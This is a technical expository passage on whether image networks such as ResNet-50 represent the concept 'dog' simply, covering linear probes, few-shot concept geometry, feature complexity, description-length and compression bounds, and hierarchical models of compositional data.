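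softmax(Wh + b)

on it. Training changes only W and b, so the probe cannot influence the network it measures. Alain and Bengio compare probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. The training problem also has no false optima in which a probe could get stuck, so a bad result does not come from an unlucky start.

They trained probes at 17 points in ResNet-50 to predict ImageNet's thousand classes. Probes on whole activation maps would have had too many weights, so they reduced each map to a single number. The table shows how often some of these probes were wrong on new photographs, where random guessing would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

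| Where the probe reads ResNet-50 | Numbers it receives | Errors, percent |
|---|---|---|
| Input pixels | 3 | 99 |
| End of the second stage | 256 | 88 |
| End of the third stage | 512 | 76 |
| First block of the fourth stage | 1,024 | 77 |
| End of the fourth stage | 1,024 | 51 |
| First block of the last stage | 2,048 | 41 |
| End of the last stage | 2,048 | 31 |

Later probes receive more numbers, which could explain some of the improvement. But the error also falls from 77 to 51 percent within the fourth stage, where the number of units stays at 1,024. Ordinary training directly encourages the classes to be separable by weighted sums only at the last layer. As Alain and Bengio point out, any separability in the earlier layers is a by-product.

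A probe for "dog" would replace the thousand labels with two, "dog" and "not dog". If it succeeded, it would show that a weighted sum of the layer's units separates photographs of dogs from other photographs. It would not show that the network uses that sum, or that the sum responds to dogs rather than to their fur.

A probe can also succeed on an untrained network, so its success wouldn't show that training made the concept readable. On handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that the layers of a network with random weights reduced the probes' error from 8 percent to 2, mostly at the first ReLU. A random layer computes many different functions of the pixels, and a probe can often find a useful combination of them. The results of a probe for "dog" therefore need to be compared with those from an untrained network of the same design.

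A probe can also succeed by memorising its training labels. A weighted sum of N units can usually split up to about 2N points into two groups, even if the groups are chosen at random. A probe on ResNet-50's 2,048 averages could therefore fit arbitrary "dog" labels on about 4,000 photographs, so only its accuracy on new photographs shows whether it has done more than memorise.

A failed probe proves little about what information a layer contains. Alain and Bengio print a photograph of a lion as a page of computer code. The code contains all the information in the photograph, but nobody could quickly recognize the lion by reading it. Similarly, an early layer may contain enough information to determine whether a picture shows a dog, even though most of the computation needed to detect the dog happens in later layers.

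### Groups before breeds

A network can distinguish dogs from other things while still confusing one breed with another. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* examines the mistakes of several networks trained on ImageNet. More than 98 percent of the mistakes were between classes in the same large group, either natural objects or artefacts, and most were between similar classes in smaller groups within these two.

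To find where in a network the groups separate, the researchers trained a linear classifier on each layer's activations. A prediction counted as correct for a group if the true and predicted classes both belonged to it, so labelling a beagle "basset" got the breed wrong but still counted as correct for dogs. Early layers separated the broadest groups almost as well as the output layer, while narrow groups needed deeper layers. AlexNet separated dogs from other classes but often confused certain breeds. GoogLeNet, which has more layers, was more accurate on closely related classes.

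Chance accuracy is higher for groups than for breeds. A classifier that picked one of the thousand classes at random would put 11.8 percent of dog photographs among the 118 breeds, but would name the right breed for only 0.1 percent. Broad groups may also differ in ways that take little processing to detect, since artefacts tend to have more straight edges than animals. "Dog" is narrower than "natural object" and broader than "beagle", so we expect it to separate somewhere between them.

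The same order appears during training. After AlexNet's first pass through the photographs, most of its mistakes were already between classes in the same large group, and smaller groups emerged in the second pass. Units in the early layers had nearly settled by then, while those in the deeper layers kept changing.

Some classes do not benefit from more depth. Although deeper, GoogLeNet was less accurate than AlexNet on "ping-pong ball" and "horizontal bar", and a classifier on one of GoogLeNet's middle layers did better on these photographs than the network's final output. The researchers suggest that such classes consist of simple features and gain nothing from further processing.

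They then added branches to AlexNet's convolutional layers and trained them to predict broad groups from the early layers and narrower ones from the later layers. After training, they removed the branches, so the final network was no larger than before. The correct label was missing from the network's top five guesses for 13.0 percent of photographs, down from 19.6 percent. Ordinary training had evidently not made the groups as easy to read from the early layers as the architecture allowed.

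### A new concept from five photographs

Probes usually learn from thousands of labelled photographs. If a concept is simple given the features, a few photographs should be enough. Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky tested this in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning* (2022), using 1,000 concepts that ResNet-50 had not seen in training, such as two small mammals, the coati and the numbat. They kept the network's weights fixed and used its 2,048 averages as the activation vector.

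Prototype learning averages the activation vectors of a few example photographs of each of two concepts, then assigns each new photograph to the concept with the nearer average. This is equivalent to a linear read-out whose weights are the difference between the two averages. Suppose a layer has two units, and the average is (4, 1) for dog photographs and (1, 3) for cat photographs, so the weights are (3, −2). The threshold is the weighted sum at the midpoint between the averages, (2.5, 2), which is 7.5 − 4 = 3.5. A new photograph at (3, 2) gives 9 − 4 = 5, which is above the threshold, so the rule labels it "dog".

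The rule was right 98.6 percent of the time with five examples of each concept, and 92.0 percent of the time with one. Guessing would be right half the time. With five examples, the same rule reached about 66 percent on raw pixels and 56 percent on an untrained ResNet-50, so training accounts for nearly all of the improvement over guessing. Networks that were better at labelling ImageNet were also better at learning new concepts, with a correlation of 0.92. Networks trained without category labels also did well.

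The 98.6 percent accuracy is for comparisons between two concepts at a time. With an error rate of 1.4 percent, a photograph would, on average, lie closer to the wrong concept's mean in about 14 of its 999 comparisons, so choosing among all thousand concepts at once is much harder than choosing between two.

ResNet-50 was trained on 118 dog breeds, so it would easily learn "dog" from a few examples. A fairer test would use a network trained on everything except dogs. *Leveraging Prior Concept Learning Improves Generalization From Few Examples* reports that networks learn new concepts much faster when they reuse representations of concepts they already know, so representations of wolves and cats should help such a network learn "dog".

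### Why so few examples are enough

The activation vectors of all photographs of one concept form a cloud. Sorscher and colleagues derive the error of the averaging rule from the shape and position of two such clouds, a and b. The error on photographs of a is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds

½ · [S + (R_b²/R_a² − 1)/m] / √(1/(D·m) + overlap).

Here m is the number of examples of each concept. R is a cloud's radius, and R² is the average squared distance of the cloud's points from its centre. S is the squared distance between the two centres divided by R_a², and D is the effective number of directions in which cloud a spreads. The overlap term measures how far the clouds spread along the line between their centres.

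The expression in square brackets comes from comparing two average squared distances. The average squared distance from a new photograph of a to the mean of m examples of a is R_a² + R_a²/m. To the mean of m examples of b, it is d² + R_a² + R_b²/m, where d is the distance between the two concepts' centres. Subtracting the first from the second gives d² + (R_b² − R_a²)/m, and dividing by R_a² gives the expression in brackets.

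This matters for a varied concept such as "dog". Suppose the cloud for dogs has a radius of 2, the cloud for dingoes has a radius of 1, and d² is 2. With one example of each, the difference for a photograph of a dog is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, so on average the photograph is closer to the dingo example than to the dog example. With five examples of each, the difference is 2 − 3/5 = 1.4, and the rule favours the right answer. The problem does not arise for photographs of dingoes. Sorscher and colleagues found many pairs of concepts with this asymmetry.

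Less obviously, the error also falls as the dimension D rises. If the radii are equal and the clouds do not overlap along the line between the centres, the formula reduces to ½ · S · √(D·m). With S = 0.5, one example and D = 20, this is 1.12, which corresponds to an error of 13 percent. With D = 80, it is 2.24, and the error is 1.3 percent. Any photograph of a dog has accidental properties, such as an odd pose or a red collar. If the cloud spreads over many directions, the accidental properties of one photograph have little in common with those of the next, so they rarely bring a new photograph closer to the wrong average.

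Cohen, Chung and colleagues (2020), in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*, reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. They randomly gave each class one of two labels and calculated how many classes a linear read-out could sort without misclassifying any image. The limit would be two classes per unit if each class were a single point, and 1/(D + ½) classes per unit if each class spread without limit in D directions. In the second case, a layer with 2,048 units could sort about 100 classes with D = 20, but only about 25 with D = 80.

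In AlexNet, the dimension of the clouds fell from above 80 in the early layers to about 20 in the last hidden layer. Their radius, measured relative to the distance between class centres, fell from above 1.4 to 0.8. Neither changed much in an untrained network. Cohen and colleagues found that the lower dimension contributed more than the smaller radius to the number of classes the layer could sort.

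The two results concern different tasks. Cohen and colleagues place the boundary with full knowledge of the clouds, so each direction in which a cloud spreads adds a constraint on the boundary. The averaging rule uses only a few examples, and extra directions reduce the effect of those examples' chance peculiarities. Cohen and colleagues also define dimension differently, counting only variation among the points that determine the best boundary.

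"Dog" is also easier to read from the features than a random grouping of classes if the breeds lie close together. Cohen and colleagues found that the centres of different classes become less correlated in later layers, which helps with random groupings but removes some of the closeness that would help with "dog". So the advantage of "dog" over a group of 118 unrelated classes may shrink towards the end of the network, even as both become easier to read. A good probe experiment would measure this advantage at every layer.

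Later studies have tested the theory on brains and on other kinds of network. St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024), in *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, applied it to a large set of brain scans. Differences in accuracy across the visual cortex came mainly from the distance between the centres of the clouds, while differences across most layers of the artificial networks came from the effective number of dimensions. So a brain area and a network layer can make a concept equally easy to learn in different ways.

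*Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026) finds that in models of images, sound and language, the accuracy of the averaging rule depends on a sparse code aligned with the class centres. Breaking this alignment while keeping the rest of the geometry removed nearly all of the rule's errors. This suggests that most mistakes come from variation in a small part of the activation space, so the overlap term may matter more than a cloud's overall size. In the same study, the rule performed near chance with shuffled labels, because the averages of random groups nearly coincide. Success with a few examples is therefore better evidence of a real grouping than success with a probe, which can fit random groups if it has enough units.

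### Scoring 10,000 directions

Probes can also measure how much of the network it takes to compute a feature. Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, did this for 10,000 directions in the layer of ResNet-50 just before the read-out. They found the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation, the method Colin and colleagues also used. The resulting dictionary had ten directions for each ImageNet class, nearly five times as many in total as the layer has units. Replacing the activations with reconstructions from the dictionary left more than 99 percent of the network's predictions unchanged.

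Ordinary mutual information cannot tell simple features from complex ones. Encrypting a photograph preserves all its information, but makes a dog in it almost impossible to find without the key. Fel and colleagues therefore count only the information that a linear probe can extract. For a feature z and a layer ℓ, this is

I_ℓ = Var(z) · R²,

where R² is the share of the variation in z that the best linear probe on layer ℓ predicts. The variance is typically around 1, so I_ℓ runs from about 0, when the layer gives no linear clue to the feature, to about 1, when a weighted sum reproduces it. The complexity of the feature is 1 minus the average over the n layers:

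K = 1 − (I₁ + I₂ + … + I_n)/n.

In a four-layer network, a probe might extract 0.9, 0.9, 1 and 1 for a patch of blue sky, which gives an average of 0.95 and a K of 0.05. If it extracts 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 1 for whiskers, the average is 0.35 and K is 0.65. A higher K means a more complex feature. One sentence in the paper reverses this scale, but in both the formula and an appendix, 0 is simple and 1 is complex.

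K measures how late a feature becomes readable, which may differ from how hard it is to compute. Fel and colleagues assume that every layer makes each feature as easy as possible for a linear probe to read. A network might instead compute a feature early but store it in a form that only later layers can unpack, which would make K too high. K also does not measure how many weights or bits the feature requires.

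To see what simple and complex features look like, the researchers grouped the 10,000 directions into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them.

| Complexity | Examples |
|---|---|
| Low | Sky, sea, lines, blurred backgrounds, watermarks |
| Medium | Parts of people, trademarks, signs of a low-quality image |
| High | Ears, curves, whiskers, insect legs |

The high score for curves is surprising, because the curve detectors in InceptionV1 are only a few layers from the pixels. The cluster in ResNet-50 may respond to something more complex than a curved line, such as a particular arrangement of curves. It was named by looking at generated images, which may not show the difference.

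ResNet-50 also processes simple and complex features differently. For the 100 simplest features, the network's shortcuts carried nearly all of the relevant information from about the third block onwards. For the 100 most complex, the shortcuts and the convolutions built up the information gradually. Complex features were more sensitive than simple ones to random noise in the pixels.

A feature's complexity had no clear relation to the number of units that carry it. A simple feature can be spread over many units, and a single unit can carry a complex one. We therefore can't judge from the few dozen units that *Net2Vec* needed for a typical object whether the object is simple in this sense.

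### Complex features and the network's decisions

The read-out is linear, so Fel and colleagues could calculate exactly how much each feature contributes to a class score. They defined a feature's importance as the average size of this contribution, whether it raised or lowered the score. After the first pass through the training photographs, importance and complexity showed no clear relation. By the end of training, the important features were mostly simple, in line with the simplicity bias other researchers have found.

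An average over all pictures favours common features. Suppose one feature has a strength of 0.5 in every picture and a weight of 2, so it contributes 1 each time. Another appears in 1 percent of pictures with a strength of 1 and a weight of 10. It contributes 10 when it appears, enough to decide the answer, but its average contribution is 0.1. For this reason, whiskers and ears could be unimportant on average and still matter a great deal in pictures of animals. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that common features tend to rank as more important.

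They also removed the most complex features step by step, and the network's accuracy fell noticeably. They call these "support features", because each has little effect alone but together they matter.

During training, complex features tended to become readable later than simple ones, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between a feature's complexity and how late it appeared. But among the top 1 percent of features by importance, average complexity fell as training continued, so these features became available in earlier layers. Fel and colleagues compare this to sediment settling at the bottom.

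But the researchers extracted new features after each pass, so the top 1 percent may not contain the same features each time. The average could fall because the network moved a feature such as "fur" to an earlier layer, or because features that were already simple became more important. The assumption that each layer makes features as readable as possible also fails early in training, as the researchers note, which would make the initial complexity look higher than it was. These results all come from one architecture with one training schedule.

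### What this means for "dog"

Ears and whiskers are among the last features ResNet-50 finishes computing. If "dog" depended entirely on parts like these, it would be complex when measured from the pixels but simple when measured from the last hidden layer, because earlier layers would already have computed the parts and a weighted sum could combine them.

But a concept can have a lower K than the parts people would use to define it. Suppose probes for "dog" extract 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 from four layers, with the early values coming from coat colours and fur. The mean is 0.6, so K is 0.4, compared with 0.65 for whiskers in the example above. An early probe for "dog" could be right about most photographs without any information about ears or whiskers, and later layers could correct its mistakes on wolves and fur coats. The finding that broad groups separate early is consistent with this.

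Fel and colleagues' dictionary has ten entries for each class and none for dogs in general, so it does not give a score for "dog". But the features associated with dogs form a tight cluster, and animal features tend to be more complex than others, which the researchers suggest is because animal classes require fine distinctions. If so, much of the complexity of ResNet-50's dog features comes from having to tell 118 breeds apart, and a network that only had to separate dogs from furniture might never develop such complex ones.

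One could measure this by fitting a "dog" direction in the last hidden layer and computing its K from probes on all earlier layers, using photographs that also include wolves and cats. Comparing the result with scores for random groups of 118 classes would show how much of it is specific to dogs. Even if probes could read "dog" from an early layer, that layer might contain only a simple rule that recognises most dogs, such as a fur detector.

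## How simple is "dog" when the features are counted too?

Once ResNet-50 has computed its last hidden layer, recognising a breed takes one weighted sum. Counting only that sum leaves out the 49 layers that turn pixels into features. Description length, the number of bits it takes to write something down, applies to both parts, so the two amounts can be added. It is unrelated to the complexity score of Fel and colleagues, which measures how late in the network a feature becomes readable.

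### Codes and programs

A code gives each possible message its own string of bits, and a message's description length is the length of its string. If the messages are the names of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and all the strings have the same length, each name takes 10 bits, since 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A code for people who mostly talk about beagles could instead give "beagle" the single bit 0 and put a 1 in front of every other name's 10 bits. "Beagle" would then take 1 bit and "airliner" 11, although neither concept has changed.

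A code cannot give every message a short string. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reviews the rule that if no string is the beginning of another, the sum of 2^(−length) over all messages is at most 1. The best code therefore uses about log₂(1/p) bits for a message of probability p, so choosing a code amounts to guessing which messages are likely.

Kolmogorov complexity makes the choice of code less arbitrary. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x in a fixed programming language. Switching to another language changes K(x) by at most the length of a translator between the two, whatever x is. For a small concept, however, the translator can be longer than the program itself, since a language could have a built-in command for "dog". No program can compute K(x) for every x, but any program that outputs x gives an upper limit.

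K also ignores running time, so a short script counts as short even if it trains a network for a week. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) describes an alternative by Finzi and colleagues that considers only programs that finish within a time limit. It selects the one that minimizes the program's length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using the program. The length of that program is the data's "epiplexity".

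For "dog", the cost of the features enters through a simple bound:

K(dog) ≤ K(features) + K(dog | features) + c.

Here "dog" is a function from pixels to yes or no, and "features" is the function from pixels to the activation vector. K(dog | features) is the length of the shortest program for "dog" that can call "features", and c is a small constant for joining the two programs. The bound holds because the joined programs compute "dog". The true K(dog) may be much smaller, because a program for "dog" can leave out features needed only for other things, such as airliners and lamps.

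### The bill for one breed

ResNet-50 has about 25.6 million parameters, and ordinary software stores each in 32 bits, or 4 bytes.

| Part of ResNet-50 | Parameters | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Read-out weights for one breed | 2,048 | 8 KB |
| Read-out for all 1,000 classes | 2.05 million | 8.2 MB |
| Everything before the read-out | about 23.5 million | about 94 MB |
| Whole network | about 25.6 million | about 102 MB |

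The features take about 11,500 times as much space as the read-out for "beagle", but the network stores them only once for all 1,000 classes. Divided evenly, that is 94 KB of features per class, plus 8 KB for the class's own weights. If every class had a separate network, the total would be 94 GB. Describing "beagle" therefore takes 94 MB if it is the only class, but only 8 KB more if the features are already stored for the other 999.

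Given the class probabilities, "dog" takes even fewer bits to describe. The 118 breeds are next to each other in the class list, so a program that adds up their probabilities needs only the numbers of the first and last breed, which take 10 bits each. If the list were in random order, picking out 118 classes from 1,000 would take about 519 bits. The description is roughly 500 bits shorter because the people who made the list put the breeds together.

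The 102 MB is only an upper limit on the length of the network's description. Many of the 32 bits in each weight make no difference to the answers. The file also records a particular order for the units in each layer, although reordering them along with their weights would not change what the network computes.

The description can be much shorter if the receiver already has ImageNet's photographs. The sender transmits the labels and the training program, including its random seed, and the receiver trains the network again. The labels take 1,281,167 × log₂ 1,000 = 12.8 million bits, or 1.6 MB, about a sixtieth of the size of the raw weights. The program adds to this total. *Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (2024) suggests the length of the source code and all the libraries it needs as an upper limit on the program's size. The total leaves out the photographs, which take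 up far more space than the network.

### Sending labels with a network

Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, used this set-up to measure how well networks compress. The sender and the receiver both have the pictures, only the sender has the labels, and the question is how few bits the sender needs. The most direct method is a two-part code, which transmits the network's weights and then the labels with the network's help:

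total = L(weights) + Σ log₂(1/pᵢ),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label of picture i. A label costs 1 bit if that probability is 0.5 and 0.15 bits if it is 0.9.

Reducing one term tends to increase the other, and the number of pictures determines which matters more. Suppose a fur detector takes 1,000 bits and is wrong about 5 percent of pictures, while a fuller dog detector takes 50,000 bits and is wrong about 1 percent. Correcting their mistakes takes 0.286 and 0.081 bits per picture, respectively. The fur detector gives the shorter total up to about 240,000 pictures, and the dog detector does beyond that. A preference for short descriptions can therefore favour a shortcut when there are few pictures and the fuller concept when there are many.

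Blier and Ollivier compared several codes for the 50,000 labels of CIFAR-10, in which "dog" is one of ten classes. Entries marked "more than" count only the weights.

| Code for the CIFAR-10 labels | Thousands of bits |
|---|---|
| No network, all ten labels equally likely | 166 |
| All weights at 32 bits | more than 428,000 |
| A network compressed for practical use | more than 14,000 |
| A network described by 2,900 numbers | more than 92.8 |
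| Variational code, which stores weights only roughly | 89.0 |
| Prequential code | 45.3 |

Sending all the weights costs over 2,500 times as much as sending the labels with no network at all. If this were the only way to describe a network, we would have to conclude that it had memorised the labels at enormous expense. The prequential code, which never transmits a weight, contradicts this:

1. The sender transmits the first few labels at full cost.
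2. Both sides train the same network on these labels, with the same random numbers.
3. The sender uses the network's predictions to shorten the next block of labels.
4. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far, and the process repeats until no labels are left.

Each label takes 0.9 bits on average this way, compared with 3.3 without a network. Once the receiver has all the labels, it can train on them and obtain the same network as the sender, which labels 93 percent of new pictures correctly. So 45,300 bits, or 5.7 KB, are enough to specify both the labels and the network to a receiver that already has the pictures and the training program. For MNIST's handwritten digits, the same code reduced the labels from 199,000 bits to 4,100.

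Even this figure includes some waste, because a large network predicts badly when it has seen few pictures. The network that gave the best result needed about 5,000 labels before its running total fell below the number of bits needed to send them without a network. In *Sequential Learning Of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) improved on the earlier results by large margins, mostly by continuing to train one network while replaying old examples. They also computed description lengths for ImageNet.

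One can estimate the network's share of the total by subtracting the number of bits the labels would take if the receiver had the final network from the start. On a graph of bits per label during training, this difference is the area between the curve and its final level, as *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) points out. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) calls the method a crude but useful starting point. Yang and colleagues proved that, for networks that fit their training labels almost perfectly, the expected difference is an upper limit on the description length of the trained weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the difference also correlated at more than 0.9 with the gap between errors on new and training pictures.

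A network can also learn randomly assigned labels. The raw size of its weights stays the same, but the description length changes. At most one in about a thousand random lists of labels can be shortened by 11 bits or more, because there are too few short programs to describe more of them. This holds for every code, including those that use a network. "Dog" takes fewer bits to describe than a random group of photographs because its label follows patterns in the pixels, whether these are whole dogs or patches of fur.

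Description length under the prequential code can also reflect the irrelevant patterns a network had to learn to ignore. Bornschein and colleagues superimposed three handwritten digits, one red, one green and one blue, and always used the red digit as the label. After training on 100,000 pictures, networks that received all three colours did about as well on new pictures as networks that received only red. But their description length was roughly 430 bits greater, because they needed more examples to learn that green and blue were irrelevant. Having to learn that a lawn is irrelevant to the label "dog" increases a network's description length in the same way.

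### What a short description guarantees

A network with a short description has had little room to memorise. There are only 2^L descriptions of L bits, so if L is small compared with the number n of training pictures, it is unlikely that any of them fits those pictures by luck. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, begin with a formula that makes this precise. With probability at least 1 − δ,

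error on new pictures ≤ error on training pictures + √((L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n).

Researchers must choose the code before they see the training pictures. For ResNet-50 at 32 bits per weight, the square root is about 15, so the formula guarantees only that the error is below roughly 1,500 percent, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 100 percent. A useful guarantee requires a network that is accurate and has a short description in that code.

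*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) was the first paper to do this for ImageNet. The researchers started with a 5.93 MB version of MobileNet, a small convolutional network designed for phones. They removed 67 percent of its weights and rounded the rest to a short list of values, which reduced the size to 452 KB. Random noise in the remaining weights hardly affected the answers, so their exact values contained some unnecessary information, and subtracting it left 350 KB. Using a tighter formula than the one above, the researchers could guarantee with 95 percent confidence that the network gets less than 96.5 percent of new photographs wrong.

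That guarantee is weak for a network that is right about most photographs, but it is better than guessing, which would be wrong 99.9 percent of the time. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues calculated that 30 KB would be short enough to give a guarantee close to the true error. Suppose a network of that size is wrong about 10 percent of the training photographs and 30 percent of new ones. The simple formula adds 26 percentage points to the training error, which guarantees an error of at most 36 percent on new photographs.

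Lotfi and colleagues reached 46.3 KB with MobileViT, which combines convolutions with a transformer. They did not compress a finished network. They wrote its weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pw,

where the starting weights θ₀ and the matrix P are random and the receiver can regenerate them from a seed. Training changes only the short list w, whose entries the researchers rounded and then stored with shorter strings for the more common values. Their tables give an error bound of 93.5 percent, though the text says 94.1. At 46.3 KB, the average class costs about 47 bytes with its share of the features included, compared with about 102 KB in the raw ResNet-50. The two networks are not equally good, however, and this bound certifies only that MobileViT labels 6.5 percent of photographs correctly.

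They also report a much stronger bound for ImageNet, 40.9 percent. To get it, they first trained a network on part of the photographs, then counted only the bits needed to change it afterwards. They warn that such a bound explains little, because nearly all the learning may have happened before the counting began. Computing it is close to testing the first network on photographs it has not seen. The bound provides no estimate of K(features) because it leaves those bits out.

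K(dog | features), however, should leave out the earlier training, because it takes the features as given. Lotfi and colleagues compared networks that learned to classify small pictures from a random start with networks that had already been trained on ImageNet. For the ImageNet-trained networks, the size covers only the changes made after that training.

| Pictures | Random start | After ImageNet |
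|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.2 KB, error below 58.2 percent | 1.0 KB, error below 35.1 percent |
| CIFAR-100 | 4.1 KB, error below 94.6 percent | 2.8 KB, error below 81.3 percent |

After pretraining on ImageNet, the ten CIFAR-10 classes together took 1.0 KB, or about 100 bytes each, far less than the 8 KB of a raw read-out for one breed. The columns are not fully comparable, because the networks also had different architectures. The second network had already learned 118 breeds from ImageNet, so the features it started with included much of what "dog" requires.

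Convolution is itself part of the code, and it can shorten the description. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one on CIFAR-10, each with 500,000 parameters, and the convolutional network had the shorter description. When they shuffled the pixels of the pictures, the convolutional network became harder to compress than the fully connected one. Using one filter at every position saves bits only if the same pattern can occur anywhere in a picture.

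Later researchers extended these bounds, mainly to language models. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) obtained bounds for models with up to 849 million parameters and found that larger models had better bounds. In the image experiments of Lotfi and colleagues, smaller networks had better bounds, although larger networks usually label new pictures more accurately. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) does not use compression, so it can give a guarantee for the original network but cannot estimate its description length.

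*Position* (2025), a critique of many such measures, gives a reason to doubt that the compression bounds explain why networks work. As the number of training pictures grows, the compressed network's error rate on them rises until it is about as high as on new pictures. The original network makes almost no errors on its training pictures. The bound may therefore describe the compression method better than it describes the original network. A figure such as 46.3 KB for "dog" applies to the less accurate compressed network and doesn't set an upper limit on the description length of the original.

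### Building a dog from interchangeable parts

The measurements show that trained networks have much shorter descriptions than their file sizes suggest, but not why. One possible reason is that pictures are made of parts, which are made of smaller parts, and different classes share these parts. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, by Francesco Cagnetta, Leonardo Petrini and colleagues, studies this with artificial data generated by the random hierarchy model.

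The model generates a picture from its label. Each class can appear as any of m groups of s large parts. Each large part can appear as any of m groups of s smaller parts, and so on for L levels, down to features such as edges. Groups that stand for the same thing are synonyms. The rules for which groups stand for which thing are random, except that no group may stand for two things.

A small example has two classes, "dog" and "cat", and three levels, with three kinds of part at each level. Each class or part above the level of edges has three synonyms, each a pair of parts from the level below. "Dog" might appear as head and body, body and tail, or head and tail. A head might appear as ear and snout, eye and ear, or snout and eye, and each of these as one of three pairs of edges. A picture is therefore a row of eight edges. Generating one takes seven choices among three options: one for the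 class, two for the large parts and four for the smaller ones. This gives 3⁷ = 2,187 different pictures of a dog and as many of a cat.

Listing a label for every picture separately takes 4,374 bits, while the 24 rules take 76. There are six rules for the classes and nine for each of the two levels of parts, and each rule picks one of nine possible pairs, which takes 3.17 bits. A third class made from the same parts needs only three more rules, or 9.5 bits, while a class with its own set of parts would need 21, or 67 bits. Most of the bits in the rules describe the parts, which all the classes share, as in ResNet-50.

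### How many examples the rules take

Cagnetta and colleagues found that sharing parts also saves examples. They trained convolutional networks with one more layer than the model has levels, and counted the training pictures needed to bring the error down to a tenth of that of guessing. With n classes, the number was close to

n · m^L.

Networks with two layers needed a number of pictures proportional to the total number that exist, which is n · m^((d−1)/(s−1)), where d = s^L is the number of features in a picture. The table shows how the two quantities grow in the dogs and cats example. The formula for deep networks is accurate only for large m, so its values in the table indicate only the rough scale.

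| Levels | Edges per picture | Possible pictures | Examples for a deep network | Bits for the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 54 | 18 | 48 |
| 3 | 8 | 4,374 | 54 | 76 |
| 4 | 16 | 28,697,814 | 162 | 105 |

Each new level triples the number of examples a deep network needs, while roughly squaring the number of possible pictures and multiplying the result by a constant.

A deep network needs fewer examples if it learns to treat synonyms alike. Once a layer gives the same response to all three versions of an ear, the next layer doesn't have to learn each version separately. Cagnetta and colleagues measured this by replacing groups in a picture with synonyms and recording how much a layer's activations changed, compared with the difference between two unrelated pictures. With too few training pictures, the activations changed considerably. With around n · m^L pictures, the change dropped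 towards zero, from the second layer onwards for the smallest groups and one layer later for each level above.

The network can use the labels alone to learn which groups are synonyms. Suppose 60 percent of the pictures with an ear in a certain position show dogs, compared with 45 percent of those with a snout there. Pictures with any of the three pairs of edges that stand for an ear will then be labeled "dog" 60 percent of the time. With ten examples of each pair, chance shifts these percentages by about 16 points, which hides the difference between ears and snouts. With a thousand examples of each, it shifts them by less than 2 points.

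The same comparison gives the formula for the number of examples. With v kinds of part at each level, the typical difference between non-synonyms, relative to the average, is √(mv/m^L). The error from having only P pictures is √(nmv/P). The two are equal when P = n · m^L. Cagnetta and colleagues also showed that one step of training on this many pictures is enough to make a simplified network, which receives a single group of features, respond alike to synonyms.

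The argument requires each small part to give some hint of the label by itself. Deep networks did little better than guessing on rules that removed all such hints, in most cases even after training on over 90 percent of all possible pictures. These rules were as short as the earlier ones, so the shortness of a rule does not guarantee that training will find it. Depth also did not help when the training method prevented the layers from learning features. In this model, a network discovers larger parts through the weak link between a patch of fur and the label "dog", the same link that sceptics suspect is the whole concept.

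### Where photographs depart from the model

For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues assumed three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, which gives an estimate of about 1,000 to 30,000 training examples. Modern networks need a similar number. But nobody has counted the levels or synonyms in real photographs, and going from 5 to 15 synonyms multiplies the estimate by 27, so the agreement is only a rough check.

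The model leaves out ambiguity. A small dark disc may be a dog's eye, its nose or a coat button, and only the surroundings show which. The model also leaves out errors in the rules, such as when a sofa hides one of the dog's ears, and it makes all synonyms equally common. Cagnetta and colleagues expect that if some synonyms were more common than others, a network would learn different features at different training set sizes. Learning ordinary dog faces might then require far fewer photographs than learning rare poses.

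Synonyms in the model are also independent of each other, so any left ear can occur with any right ear. In a photograph, the ears match, and both go with a certain coat and muzzle. A network can use these regularities to shorten its description further, or to do without representing the larger parts. BagNets correctly label most ImageNet photographs from patches 33 pixels wide, whereas in the model a single small group is only weak evidence of the class.

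Which parts are interchangeable depends on the labels. Either a floppy ear or a pointed one can indicate "dog", but a network that has to tell a beagle from a husky must distinguish them. Training on breeds therefore encourages a network to treat a beagle's ear the same from different angles, but doesn't directly encourage it to treat all dogs' ears alike. A network trained only on "dog" and "not dog" could merge the two kinds of ear early and might need fewer bits for its features, but it would have no other classes to divide those bits among.

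## Do networks arrive at the human concept, and what follows for other concepts?

A network that already detects snouts, fur and ears for other labels needs to learn very little more to detect dogs. Some researchers believe that the world similarly makes certain concepts easy to learn for learners in general, so very different learners end up with the same ones. If "dog" is such a concept, a network's signal for dogs should resemble the human concept, because people learned theirs from the same world.

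### Three versions of the claim

Olah and colleagues claim that similar features and circuits form in different networks, and call this universality. In AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a 50-layer ResNet, they found curve detectors and units that respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. They saw the same kinds of unit in networks trained on places instead of ImageNet. They call this evidence anecdotal because it covers only a couple of simple features. They also note that a fur detector in one network and a dog-body detector in another would respond to nearly the same photographs. To show that the dog-head circuit is universal, researchers would have to find its features in several networks and check that similar weights connect them.

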